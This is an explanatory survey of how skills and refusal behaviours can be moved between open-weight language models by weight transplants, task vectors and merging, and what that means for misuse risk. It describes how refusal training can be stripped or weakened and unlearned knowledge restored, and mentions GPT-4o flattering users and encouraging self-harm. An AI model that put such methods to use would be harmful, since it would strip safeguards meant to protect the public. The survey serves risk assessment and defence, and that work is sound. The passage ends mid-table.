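# Moving capabilities and safety behaviours between open-weight AI models: the misuse risk and the proposed safeguards

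## What it means to move a capability between open-weight models

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The weights (or parameters) are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what the model does. Two models of the same design arrange these numbers in the same way, so someone who has both can copy numbers from one into the other, which sometimes transfers a skill. Researchers use this technique for ordinary purposes, such as building a model that solves mathematics problems in Japanese. In principle, it could also give a model a dangerous skill or undo the training that makes it decline harmful requests.

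The supply of open-weight models keeps growing. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that Chinese open releases have continued since DeepSeek released a capable open-weight model in January 2025, even though observers have speculated since then that Beijing would eventually force a more closed approach. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the leading open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones on prominent benchmarks.

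### Layers, training stages and refusal

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers, about thirty in the small models common in transfer experiments. Each layer has two main parts. Attention carries information between tokens, so the model can treat "bank" differently after "river" than after "savings". The multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's list separately. Both parts consist mainly of weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. In the simplest case, a matrix *W* turns an incoming list *x* into a new list *y = Wx*. Replacing *W* changes the result for every later input, whereas an instruction typed into a chat affects only that chat. Researchers call intermediate results such as *y* activations. Activations vary with the text, while the weights stay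 fixed until someone edits them or trains the model further.

Training happens in stages. In pretraining, which takes most of the computing power, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Developers use fine-tuning and related methods, together called post-training, to turn a base model into an assistant. Other people use fine-tuning to adapt models to law, medicine or Hungarian. A popular base model can therefore have many descendants whose weights still resemble one another.

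Bengio and colleagues define a capability as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them under specific conditions. A safety behaviour is a trained disposition about when to use a capability. The most studied example is refusal, the habit of declining harmful requests. Training can change a model's behaviour while leaving the underlying capability mostly intact. For example, a model fine-tuned never to discuss chess openings would probably still hold most of what it had read about them, and only its readiness to answer would have changed. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) explains that pretraining usually supplies broad capabilities, and post-training largely determines whether and when the model refuses. This suggests that weakening refusal means undoing a late and comparatively small change, while adding a capability means bringing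 in something that may have taken a great deal of pretraining to build.

### Parameter surgery and the two training routes

Several operations can give a model a skill by editing its weights directly, without training it on examples of that skill. Weight transplantation replaces chosen matrices in a recipient model with the matching ones from a donor. Model merging combines the weights of two or more models into one, for example by averaging them. A third operation adds to the recipient's weights a task vector, which is a fine-tuned model's weights minus those of its base model.

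Moving a capability can be simple, as a harmless example shows. *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) combines two fine-tuned versions of one base model, a mathematics specialist trained in English and a language specialist trained on general instructions in another language. The aim is a model that does mathematics in the second language, for which mathematics training data may not exist. The procedure keeps the mathematics specialist's middle layers and replaces its top and bottom layers with the language specialist's. Where the two sets of layers meet, it averages the specialists' parameters as a buffer, though this gave no statistically significant benefit in the experiments. The paper's explanation is that neither specialist had trained for long, so their parameters had not drifted far apart.

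A model can also gain a new skill through training, in two ways. The more familiar is to fine-tune it on examples of the skill, which requires suitable data and some computing power but no donor model. The other is to train it on a second model's outputs. This doesn't require access to the second model's weights, so even a closed model can serve as the teacher. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* that training open-weight models on a safeguarded model's apparently harmless answers closed about 40% of the gap in a hazardous capability between those models and an unrestricted frontier model.

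### Adding a skill, restoring a skill, changing a safety behaviour

Parameter surgery could contribute to misuse in three ways. The simplest is to add a skill that the recipient model never had, as in the layer-swapping example. This requires a donor model that already has the skill, or several donors that have its components.

A second form of transfer restores a skill that the recipient's developer removed. Developers sometimes apply unlearning, which edits a trained model to remove knowledge. The natural donor is then an earlier version of the same model, if someone still has a copy. In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) ran text through the early layers of such a precursor and passed the resulting activations to the later layers of the modified model. This restored access to knowledge that unlearning had suppressed. They swapped activations, not weights, but the computation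 is the same as in a hybrid with the precursor's early layers and the modified model's later ones. They warn that such a reversal does not establish where the model stores the knowledge. The unlearning edit may have been in the early layers, or the later layers may only have been unable to correct for the early layers' output.

A model can also lose skills by accident, when specialising in one subject makes it worse at another. Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) worked on this benign case in *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, using a mathematics model that had become worse at science than its general-purpose counterpart.

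The remaining form of transfer changes a safety behaviour, either adding or removing it, and leaves the recipient's abilities roughly as they were. Zong and colleagues copied weights from safety-trained models into matched models without that training, then tested the hybrids on harmful prompts that the donor refused and the recipient answered. In one of the two model families, the hybrid refused 19 of 30 such prompts when they copied all the MLP weights, and 5 of 30 when they copied the attention weights. The MLP hybrid also picked up some of the donor's over-refusal, refusing 11 of 30 harmless prompts that the donor had wrongly refused. In the second family, copying all the MLP weights caused no over-refusal, but that test used only five harmless prompts.

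Importing refusal can make unsafe adapters safer. Public repositories distribute thousands of adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialise a model for a field, and many lack the refusal behaviour that responsible training would have given them. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) built a translator that maps an unsafe adapter to a safer one by changing only its weights, and report that it worked on 12 of 14 adapters downloaded from a public hub. But a method that can strengthen refusal can often weaken it. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which presents a patch for restoring refusal, acknowledges that someone could repurpose the patch to remove refusal and recommends controlled release of its files. *Steer2Edit* (2026) calls weight editing "inherently dual-use" and adds that edited models may circulate without a clear record of their origin.

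### What a transfer needs

The first requirement is a donor model with the right trait, and how hard it is to find one depends on what is being transferred. A rare skill may have no open-weight donor, but many models can be donors for weakening refusal, including base models that never went through safety training. Sharma and Trivedi found that activations from the base model reduced refusal in most of the six safety-trained models they tested.

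The two sets of weights must also be compatible. At a minimum, a replacement matrix must have the same shape as the original. Jin and colleagues ask for a shared architecture and tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), and preferably a shared pretrained ancestor. Ancestry matters because a number's position inside a model has no fixed meaning. Separate training runs can produce similar internal organisation but place it in different positions, as two libraries can shelve the same books in different orders. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) reports this pattern in image models pretrained on different data, and *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) describes an attempt to translate an update between models that differ in width, depth or pretraining. Such work may loosen these requirements,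 but nearly all the language-model experiments described so far stay within one model family.

Even within a model family, a capability is harder to move when the two models' weights are far apart. The mathematics model that Jin and colleagues tried to repair had been further pretrained on a large body of mathematical text, which moved its weights a long way from those of its sibling model. Three standard merging methods barely raised its science score, from 12.3 to between 13.0 and 13.4.

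Finally, the person doing the transfer has to find the relevant parameters. Some methods use a coarse rule, such as taking the middle layers or all the MLP weights. Jin and colleagues instead ran the same sample questions through both models, noted where the activations differed most, and copied only the weights behind those differences, 4.73% of the total. Another method is to try many combinations and keep the one that scores best. Comparing activations and searching through combinations both require examples of the skill, so a transfer "without training" can still depend on data. For a dangerous skill, that data may be as hard to get as the donor model.

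### Why not simply use the donor?

If a downloadable model already has a dangerous skill, a malicious user can run that model instead of transferring the skill to another. Transfer can therefore be judged by its marginal risk, which Bengio and colleagues describe as the extent to which a release raises risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. By that standard, transfer adds risk only if the combined model does something that neither parent does alone, or if transfer provides a skill with fewer resources than fine-tuning would.

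*Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024) provides the best evidence from a harmless capability that a merged model can outperform every model it was made from. Akiba, Shing and colleagues merged one Japanese language model and two English mathematics models, all descended from the same base, and tested the result on 250 mathematics problems in Japanese. The three parent models scored 9.6, 18.4 and 30.0 per cent, and the merged model scored 52.0 per cent.

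Two details limit how much this result should persuade a sceptic. An answer counted as correct only if the reasoning was in Japanese, so an English mathematics model could lose marks on problems it had solved. The merged model also scored far below GPT-4, a closed commercial model that was the strongest system available to the public at the time and scored 78.8 on the same test. A merged model that outperforms its parents adds risk only where people don't already have access to a better model.

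Jin and colleagues' repair of the mathematics model gives a less favourable picture. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Science, nine languages | Mathematics, English and Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| General model (donor) | 25.5 | 78.0 |
| Mathematics model (recipient) | 12.3 | 88.2 |
| Recipient after transfer | 16.0 | 87.4 |
| Recipient after fine-tuning only | 16.7 | 81.2 |
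| Recipient after transfer and fine-tuning | 19.2 | 85.0 |

The donor is the best choice for science questions in those nine languages, and anyone who needs both subjects could keep both models and send each question to the better one. The science questions come from GPQA, a multiple-choice test with four options, on which random guessing would score about 25. The donor barely reaches that score and the recipient falls well below it, so part of what the transfer recovered may be the ability to give a valid answer rather than scientific knowledge.

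Using models side by side is a serious alternative for malicious users too. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that people can split a harmful task between two models and succeed far more often than with either one alone, without changing any weights. Moving a capability from one model into another would then matter mainly for tasks that are hard to split because a single step requires both skills.

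The evidence is mixed on whether moving a capability takes less work than fine-tuning. Akiba and colleagues fine-tuned each parent model on the same 1,069 problems that had guided their merging. The best result was 43.2, below the merged model's 52.0, and fine-tuning also tended to damage the models' general Japanese, which merging had improved. But the merged model was the best from a search over 1,000 trials, scored on those problems, and it isn't clear that such a search takes less work than fine-tuning. Off-the-shelf merging methods without a search scored 4.4, 35.2 and 0.0, all worse than the best fine-tuned model. In the other study, transfer alone roughly matched fine-tuning on science (16.0 against 16.7) and did less harm to the recipient's mathematics.

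The effort a transplant can save also depends on why the recipient lacks the skill. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares unlearning a skill with removing the relevant text before pretraining. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, fine-tuning restored an unlearned skill with 13 times fewer tokens than it needed to teach a skill whose text the strictest filter had removed. If a developer has relied on unlearning, a transplant would therefore save little, because ordinary fine-tuning already takes little training. It could save more when the skill was missing from pretraining, if a compatible donor exists.

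The sceptic's argument, that a person could just run the donor model, is strongest against adding a skill. It is also fairly strong against restoring one, since a person who has the earlier version can run it unless the later version is much better in other respects. The argument is weak against removing refusal, because the recipient is the capable model and the donor is useful only for its lack of refusal. Fine-tuning can also remove refusal, so the open question is whether surgery is easier.

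### Why a release is final and outside filters do not bind

Anyone assessing these possibilities has to get the answer right before release, because the developer cannot recall the weights afterwards. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. A hosting site can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual users, but copies already on private machines remain, and the developer cannot make anyone install a corrected version. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes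 this as having "no undo button", and Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also starts from the point that developers lose control once they publish the weights.

Transfer makes this permanence more of a concern. Testing before release can cover only the donors that exist at the time, not a compatible specialist model that somebody publishes two years later. Every earlier version of a model also remains a possible donor for restoring what later versions lack. So far, the concern is about future misuse. *Beyond the Binary* reports no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but cautions that this absence is not evidence of safety.

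Filters also protect closed models. These separate programs check a model's inputs and outputs and block anything harmful. They work because the developer runs the model on its own servers, where every request has to pass through the filters. Someone who has the weights can run the model without them, a step that Casper and colleagues describe as trivial. Any safeguard meant to constrain that person has to be in the weights themselves, where editing and further training can alter it. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that the practical aim is to make doing so burdensome enough.

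## The theory of why weight changes carry over

A model's weights work together, so it isn't obvious why a change learned in one network would be useful in another. Theorists have worked out conditions under which it should be. These are easiest to meet when both models share a base model, and harder when each was pretrained separately. Even with a shared base, it is uncertain whether a complicated skill can meet them.

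### Task vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the task vector, on which most later methods build. If θ₀ stands for the base model's weights and θ_ft for the fine-tuned model's, then, weight by weight:

τ = θ_ft − θ₀

Adding the task vector τ to the base weights θ₀ at strength λ gives a new model with weights θ₀ + λτ. If λ is 1, the result is the fine-tuned model. If λ is 0.5, the weights move half as far, and a negative λ moves the model away from the task. Task vectors from several fine-tuned models can also be summed. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 after fine-tuning on chess and 0.49 after fine-tuning on cooking. The task vector entries for that weight are +0.03 and −0.01, and adding both to the base weight gives 0.52.

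This crude arithmetic worked surprisingly well. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on eight image-classification tasks. Models built by adding two task vectors kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of models fine-tuned separately on each task, and the best model built from all eight vectors kept 91.2%. They also fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. This cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% and barely affected the model's predictions of ordinary text. A random vector of the same size left toxicity at 4.8%, so the reduction depended on the direction of the change.

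They also combined task vectors by analogy. To improve recognition of sketched lions without using any sketches of lions, they took the task vector for sketched dogs, added the one for real lions and subtracted the one for real dogs. Across four such cases, accuracy rose by an average of 3.4 percentage points over the base model.

In all these experiments, the models being combined started from the same pretrained weights.

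### Why a shared base makes sums work

The clearest explanation covers the shortest possible fine-tuning. Training lowers a model's loss, a number that measures its error on the training data. The gradient ∇L records how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, so training moves the weights the opposite way. If two copies of a base model each take one step of size η, on tasks 1 and 2, their task vectors are

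τ₁ = −η∇L₁(θ₀) and τ₂ = −η∇L₂(θ₀)

and the sum is −η∇(L₁ + L₂)(θ₀). That is exactly the step the base model would have taken if it had trained on both tasks together. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) makes this argument for one pass of plain gradient descent over the data, and shows that it holds approximately for longer training, with a bound on the error for feed-forward networks. The argument depends on θ₀ being the same in both expressions. With two different starting points, the gradients describe slopes at two different places, and their sum is no longer a training step for either model.

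Real fine-tuning takes many steps, so researchers looked for a reason why sums should still work after the weights have moved some distance. One candidate was that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the model's output f responds almost linearly:

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τᵀ∇f(x; θ₀)

If a linear approximation of the model were accurate, the effects of two task vectors would add up. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) tested this in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* by applying summed task vectors to a linear approximation of CLIP. Average accuracy fell by about 10 to 14 points in all three model sizes, so adding task vectors must work partly through nonlinear effects.

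Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues proposed a different condition, weight disentanglement. On inputs from task 1, the combined model should behave as if only τ₁ had been added, and likewise for every other task. On inputs that belong to none of the tasks, it should behave like the base model. They measured how often adding a second task vector changed the model's predictions on the first task. Predictions rarely changed close to the base model, but changed more often when the vectors were scaled above their original size. Randomly initialised networks didn't have the property, which suggests that pretraining creates it.

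Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* that disentanglement describes successful task arithmetic without explaining it, and they suggest a cause. In the linear approximation, the interference that task 2's update causes on an input x from task 1 is τ₂ᵀ∇f(x; θ₀), a sum with one term per weight. If the two tasks use entirely separate internal features, each term is zero, either because the weight has no influence on task 1's output or because training on task 2 did not change it. Liu and colleagues prove that this separation is sufficient for disentanglement, but concede that it rarely holds in practice. When two tasks share a feature, the weights involved usually both influence task 1's output and change during training on task 2, so the updates interfere.

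Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks were nearly perpendicular, except when the tasks were related, such as three that all involved reading digits. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) treats this near-perpendicularity as critical to adding task vectors. But it is weaker evidence than it looks that the vectors can be added without interference. Two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, and perpendicular updates can still interfere if both affect the same outputs.

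*On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) reports that the combined model's internal features are approximately the sum of the features in the two separately edited models. The paper leaves open why summed features should produce a model that can do both tasks.

All these accounts imply that small updates carry over better than large ones. *Model Merging* (2026) attributes much of the interference between updates to curvature, which makes the slope at θ₀ a worse predictor of the effect of adding updates together the further fine-tuning moves the weights. This fits the trouble Jin and colleagues had merging their further-pretrained mathematics model.

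### The same features in different coordinates

Weight changes are harder to carry over between separately pretrained models. Swapping two internal units in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the weight matrices but not what the network computes. A layer with a thousand units therefore has an enormous number of equivalent orderings, and nothing makes two training runs arrive at the same one. Features also need not correspond to single units, so two models can differ by a rotation as well as a reordering.

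*Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* measures the mismatch between two such image models in two ways. The first measure is how closely the models agree on which inputs are similar, regardless of where they store the information. The second compares their activations position by position. The models scored high on the first and extremely low on the second. A suitable rotation raised the second score substantially, so much of the mismatch came from the models using different coordinates.

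Moving an update between such models can make the recipient worse at the task. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, using the same kind of approximation. Let g be the gradient of the recipient's loss on the task. A small donor update τ_A changes that loss by about gᵀτ_A. Fine-tuning produced τ_A by lowering the donor's loss, so gᵀτ_A may still be positive for the recipient. Their remedy uses a few labelled examples to estimate the sign of each entry of g, then discards every entry of τ_A that would raise the recipient's loss. The remaining update must lower the loss if it is small enough, but it may carry over little of the skill.

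### Aligning two models before moving an update

A more direct approach is to translate the weight change into the recipient model's coordinates. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* does this with THESEUS, a method that needs sample inputs but no further training of the recipient.

The same text or images go through both models. For a given layer, the method records what enters and what leaves. Each recording is a table H with one row per token and one column per internal feature, so model A's table and model B's table have matching rows but different columns. The method then looks for two matrices that turn A's columns into B's, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs:

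H_in,A T_in ≈ H_in,B and H_out,A T_out ≈ H_out,B

Each T must satisfy TTᵀ = I, where I is the identity matrix, so it may rotate, reflect or reorder the features but not stretch them. Without this restriction, many matrices could fit a small sample equally well, and some would greatly amplify directions that the sample barely covers.

The restriction also makes it easy to compute the best T, the one that minimises the squared difference between H_A T and H_B. Since T can't stretch anything, the size of H_A T is fixed, so minimising the difference is the same as maximising the overlap between the two tables. For a given T, that overlap depends only on the matrix C = H_AᵀH_B. A standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, writes C as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain the rotations and Σ the stretching. Dropping Σ gives the best T, which is UVᵀ. Finding T under this restriction is known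 as the orthogonal Procrustes problem.

The update can now follow. In model A, the task vector τ_A changes the layer's outputs by H_in,A τ_Aᵀ. Model B's update should produce the same change, expressed in B's coordinates:

H_in,B τ_Bᵀ ≈ H_in,A τ_Aᵀ T_out

Replacing H_in,B with H_in,A T_in turns this into the requirement T_in τ_Bᵀ = τ_Aᵀ T_out. Because T_in T_inᵀ = I, the choice τ_Bᵀ = T_inᵀ τ_Aᵀ T_out satisfies it. Transposing both sides gives the rule:

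τ_B = T_outᵀ τ_A T_in

Read from right to left, the rule converts B's input into A's coordinates, applies A's update and converts the result back. The paper derives the rule slightly differently, by matching how each token's change aligns with every token's original output. This works even when the models have different widths, because the comparison is between tokens and doesn't refer to particular features.

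The paper prints the final formula with the transposes the other way round, as T_out τ_A T_inᵀ. With the shapes the paper defines, that product is undefined when the models differ in width. The form above appears in the preceding line of the paper's derivation and in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*.

For example, suppose a layer in model A tracks two features, first "the text is about chess" and second "the text mentions a bishop". Fine-tuning on chess articles has made the layer raise the chess feature whenever the bishop feature is active. Rows of the weight update stand for outputs and columns for inputs, so the update has a single 1 in row one, column two. Model B tracks the same features in the opposite order, so T swaps them on both the input and output sides of the layer.

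```
τ_A = | 0  1 |      T = | 0  1 |      Tᵀ τ_A T = | 0  0 |
      | 0  0 |          | 1  0 |                 | 1  0 |
```

If τ_A were added directly to model B, it would raise B's first feature in response to its second. The chess feature would then raise the bishop feature, which is the reverse of what happens in model A. After translation, the 1 sits in row two, column one, and the bishop feature raises the chess feature, as it did in model A. The swap is derived from the recordings. A text about a cathedral gives (0, 1) in model A and (1, 0) in model B, while a text about pawns gives (1, 0) in model A and (0, 1) in model B, and only a swap matches both pairs. The misprinted formula gives the right answer here because a swap is its own transpose, but it would give the wrong answer if there were three features and each had moved along one place.

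Real layers have hundreds or thousands of features, and two models may not have learned the same ones. A rotation can't create a feature that the recipient lacks. In tests, THESEUS recovered only part of the improvement that direct fine-tuning gives.

*Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* argues that activations alone are a weak basis for the output map because they do not show which outputs matter for the task. In plain gradient descent, each training step changes a weight matrix by the product of the activation entering the layer and the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. A task vector is the sum of these products, so the paper concludes that the output map should align the two models' gradients. Computing gradients requires examples with known answers, so the person making the transfer must already have some data for the skill.

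*Training-Free Knowledge Transfer Across Model Scales through Activation-Guided Pruning* (2026) questions whether such precise matching is necessary. Its method adds small amounts of a larger donor's most active weights to a smaller recipient, which the paper compares to adding a concentrated extract rather than transplanting matched parts. If this view is right, matching is one way to make a transfer work but not a requirement for every transfer. In support, the paper reports that choosing donor weights by activity worked better than cruder selection, but this does not show what the added weights do inside the recipient.

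### Does a skill sit in separable parameters?

Adding a complete task vector doesn't require knowing which weights hold a skill, but transplanting selected weights does. Transplanting also assumes that the skill is held in parameters that can be moved from one model to another and still work. *Uncovering Separable and Composable Skill Mechanisms in Vision-Language Models* (2026) splits this assumption into two requirements. A skill's components should contribute more to that skill than to any other (separability), and they should combine with other components to form more complex abilities (composability).

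The best evidence for separability comes from attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of each layer. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) identified the heads responsible for a skill by switching off random groups of heads and measuring the effect on that skill. It tested mathematics, coding, rhyming and swearing in models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Switching off as few as five heads cut performance on the chosen skill by up to 60% and left unrelated skills largely intact. Skills tended to be more concentrated in larger models.

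This shows that the heads are necessary for the skill, but a transplant works only if they are also sufficient. Bair and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, reporting that the model did poorly when they kept a skill's heads and switched off most of the others. They also found "universal" heads whose removal damaged many skills at once. Someone who copied only the specialised heads would rely on the recipient model for everything else.

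Jin and colleagues make a similar case for channels, the individual numbers in a layer's output. For each subject and language, they picked out the 1% of channels whose activations differed most between their mathematics model and its general-purpose sibling. They describe the resulting sets as largely disentangled. Their figures support a narrower claim:

| Pair of abilities | Shared channels |
|---|---|
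| English mathematics and Arabic mathematics | 25.3% |
| English mathematics and English science | 67.6% |
| Arabic mathematics and Arabic science | 80.9% |

The selected channels depended more on language than on subject, so moving the channels for English mathematics would also move most of those for English science. They overlapped by only 3.8% to 5.6% with the channels whose weights differed most between the two models. The channels that are active when a model uses a skill may therefore not be the ones that training changed to produce it.

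In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) make the opposing case, mostly from small networks that they could study in full. The networks had to decide whether the number of 1s at certain positions in a string was odd or even. The easy tasks used four positions each, and a hard task combined four easy ones, so it used sixteen. When the training data included the easy tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard one. Without the easy tasks, none of 40 learned it within two billion examples.

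Skills can therefore depend on simpler skills, and the parts of the network specific to the harder skill may be useless without the simpler ones. Michaud and colleagues also trained networks on two separate families of tasks, then deleted as many neurons as they could while preserving one combined skill. They could often partly recover the other skill with a little further training, because the two skills shared neurons. The amount of overlap varied with the random starting weights. Where skills are located in one model may therefore be a poor guide to where they are in another, even when the design and training data are the same.

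Components can also interfere with each other. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, searched for up to three heads whose removal would improve a skill, and found some in all 12 combinations of model and task they tried. The largest gain was in arithmetic, where one model's accuracy rose from 70.4% to 83.5%. They also proved that when a simplified model is trained on two tasks that require conflicting uses of one input, ordinary training can concentrate that feature in one head, so that deleting the head helps one task and hurts the other. The proof shows one way such conflicts can arise, but doesn't establish that it caused the gains in the language models. A transplanted head could therefore suppress something the recipient already does well.

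If skills are separable, copying a small, well-chosen set of weights should transfer most of a skill with few side effects. If they are spread out and shared, a small transplant should carry only a fragment of the skill, and a larger one should damage other abilities. Moving whole layers or a complete task vector would then probably work better, preferably into a close relative of the donor that can supply the missing parts. Jin and colleagues recovered some science ability with little loss in mathematics, a result between these two predictions.

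Success with a partial transplant wouldn't prove that a skill has a particular location, because a skill can be both spread out and redundant. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Editability of Delta Parameters in Post-Trained Models*, damaged the changes that post-training had made to several models and tested what survived. In some tests they shuffled the sizes of the changes among positions, and in others they reversed the direction of some changes and rescaled the rest. One 8-billion-parameter language model still performed reasonably well on school mathematics problems with up to 60% of the changes reversed. If so many different versions of an update work, copying only a fraction of it could work too. However, Tang and colleagues put the damaged updates back on their original base, where everything else still fitted. Shuffling also reduced performance more on tasks that relied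 on reasoning than on tasks that relied on knowledge.

Even if researchers know where a skill sits in a model, they may not know where to edit the model to change that skill. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work by Hase and colleagues, in which a standard method for locating facts in a model failed to identify the best layers for changing them.

### Why the theory cannot settle the case of a dangerous skill

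Most of these results concern simple tasks such as classifying images or doing arithmetic. A dangerous skill worth transferring would probably involve many steps and combine several abilities, but weight disentanglement only covers inputs that belong to a single task. For example, a mathematics problem in Japanese belongs neither to a set of English mathematics problems nor to a set of general Japanese instructions. If disentanglement held strictly, a merged model would handle that problem exactly as the base model does, so merging would not help.

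Akiba and colleagues' merged model nevertheless did much better than its parent models on such problems. The most likely explanation is that the updates affected features that both abilities use. In a simpler case, Ilharco and colleagues found that the task vector for one set of digit images improved accuracy on another. The overlap that causes interference may therefore also allow skills to combine, and no theorem yet predicts which effect will be stronger.

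The conditions are also hard to check in advance. Measuring disentanglement requires both task vectors and test inputs for both tasks, and an evaluator who has these could build the combined model and test it directly. Liu and colleagues consider the separation of features too abstract to enforce directly, so they use the angles between weights as an indirect sign of it. The theory can therefore help explain why a given transfer might fail, but it doesn't provide a way to calculate the probability that a complex skill will survive one.

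Subtracting a model's entire post-training update returns exactly the base model, which has no refusal training but also lacks everything useful that post-training added. Removing refusal while keeping the rest is possible only to the extent that the two occupy different parts of the update, so the separability question applies to safety behaviours as well as to skills.

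## Experiments that moved ordinary skills between models

In theory, a skill should move easily between closely related models and poorly between models pretrained separately. Experiments with harmless skills mostly support this, but even two snapshots from a single training run can be too far apart for a skill to move easily between them.

### Copying selected channels between siblings

Jin and colleagues designed their method, ACT, for models that share a base model. It finds the channels whose activations differ most between donor and recipient, and moves the recipient's weights in those channels part of the way towards the donor's. They then fine-tune the recipient in the ordinary way to help the transplanted weights work with the rest.

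About 99% of channels differed in activation by less than 4.5 on average, while a few differed far more. Jin and colleagues conclude that the activity related to an ability is typically concentrated in under 5% of channels. However, copying those channels from a general-purpose model into a mathematics model closed only 28% of the gap between their science scores. This suggests that the channels don't account for most of the ability, unless the recipient's long mathematical training had left the rest of the model unable to use them.

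The fine-tuning step updated every weight and used 33,000 examples, 1,500 for each of 22 combinations of language and subject, though Jin and colleagues call it lightweight. The same fine-tuning gave a science score of 19.2 after ACT and scores between 15.7 and 17.4 after three standard merging methods, so choosing the channels carefully added about two or three points.

Careful selection mattered much less in a second experiment, which combined three specialists fine-tuned from Llama 2, each with 13 billion parameters:

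| Model | Mathematics | Science | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics specialist | 63.6 | 24.1 | 12.2 |
| Science specialist | 34.0 | 28.1 | 32.3 |
| Code specialist | 55.2 | 23.4 | 36.6 |
| Merged with ACT | 66.8 | 24.3 | 34.2 |
| Merged by adding task vectors | 68.4 | 24.6 | 31.7 |

Both merged models beat the mathematics specialist at mathematics and kept most of the code specialist's ability, but lost most of the science specialist's small lead. Plain addition averaged 41.6, about the same as ACT's 41.8. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the Llama specialists having received only ordinary fine-tuning on limited data. The specialists' activations typically differed by about 0.1, compared with about 1 for the mathematics model and its sibling.

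### Moving an update to another version of the same model

When a developer releases a new version of a base model, anyone who fine-tuned the old version has to decide whether to repeat the fine-tuning on the new one. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tested reusing the earlier fine-tuning on Llama models with 8 billion parameters. They took the update that turns the Llama 3.0 base model into an assistant and added it to the Llama 3.1 base model, without training or alignment. They also did the reverse.

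| Model | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Following instructions | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 base | 55.6 | 17.3 | 34.5 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3.0 base with 3.1's update | 82.8 | 44.7 | 76.6 | 25.9 |
| Llama 3.0 assistant | 81.1 | 28.8 | 76.6 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 56.6 | 19.3 | 36.4 | 21.9 |
| Llama 3.1 base with 3.0's update | 79.8 | 29.9 | 83.3 | 32.6 |
| Llama 3.1 assistant | 86.5 | 50.3 | 80.5 | 31.3 |

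Competition mathematics gives the clearest evidence. The older base with the newer update scored 44.7, far above the 28.8 of its own assistant version, while the newer base with the older update scored 29.9. The score depended mainly on the update, so most of what post-training had added in this subject moved with it. The rise in science from 21.9 to 32.6 is less convincing because the base model started below chance, as Jin and colleagues' mathematics model did.

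The shortcut also worked for languages, with mixed benefits. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.0 assistant on Turkish and added the resulting update to the Llama 3.1 assistant, whose score on a multiple-choice knowledge test in Turkish rose from 27.7 to 43.2. The fine-tuned Llama 3.0 also scored 43.2, so the transfer offered no advantage over it on this test. In Malagasy, the updated Llama 3.1 scored 1.5 points higher than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0. In Sinhala, Llama 3.1 was already better than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0, and the update lowered its score slightly.

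To find out how close two versions must be, Lin and colleagues used five snapshots from the pretraining of a single model, OLMo 2, which has 7 billion parameters. Snapshots A, B and C come from the main stage of pretraining, after 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps. D and E come from a shorter second stage on higher-quality and more specialised data, after 6,000 and 12,000 further steps. They fine-tuned each snapshot on the same mathematics examples and added each update to the other four. The scores are for school mathematics:

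| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
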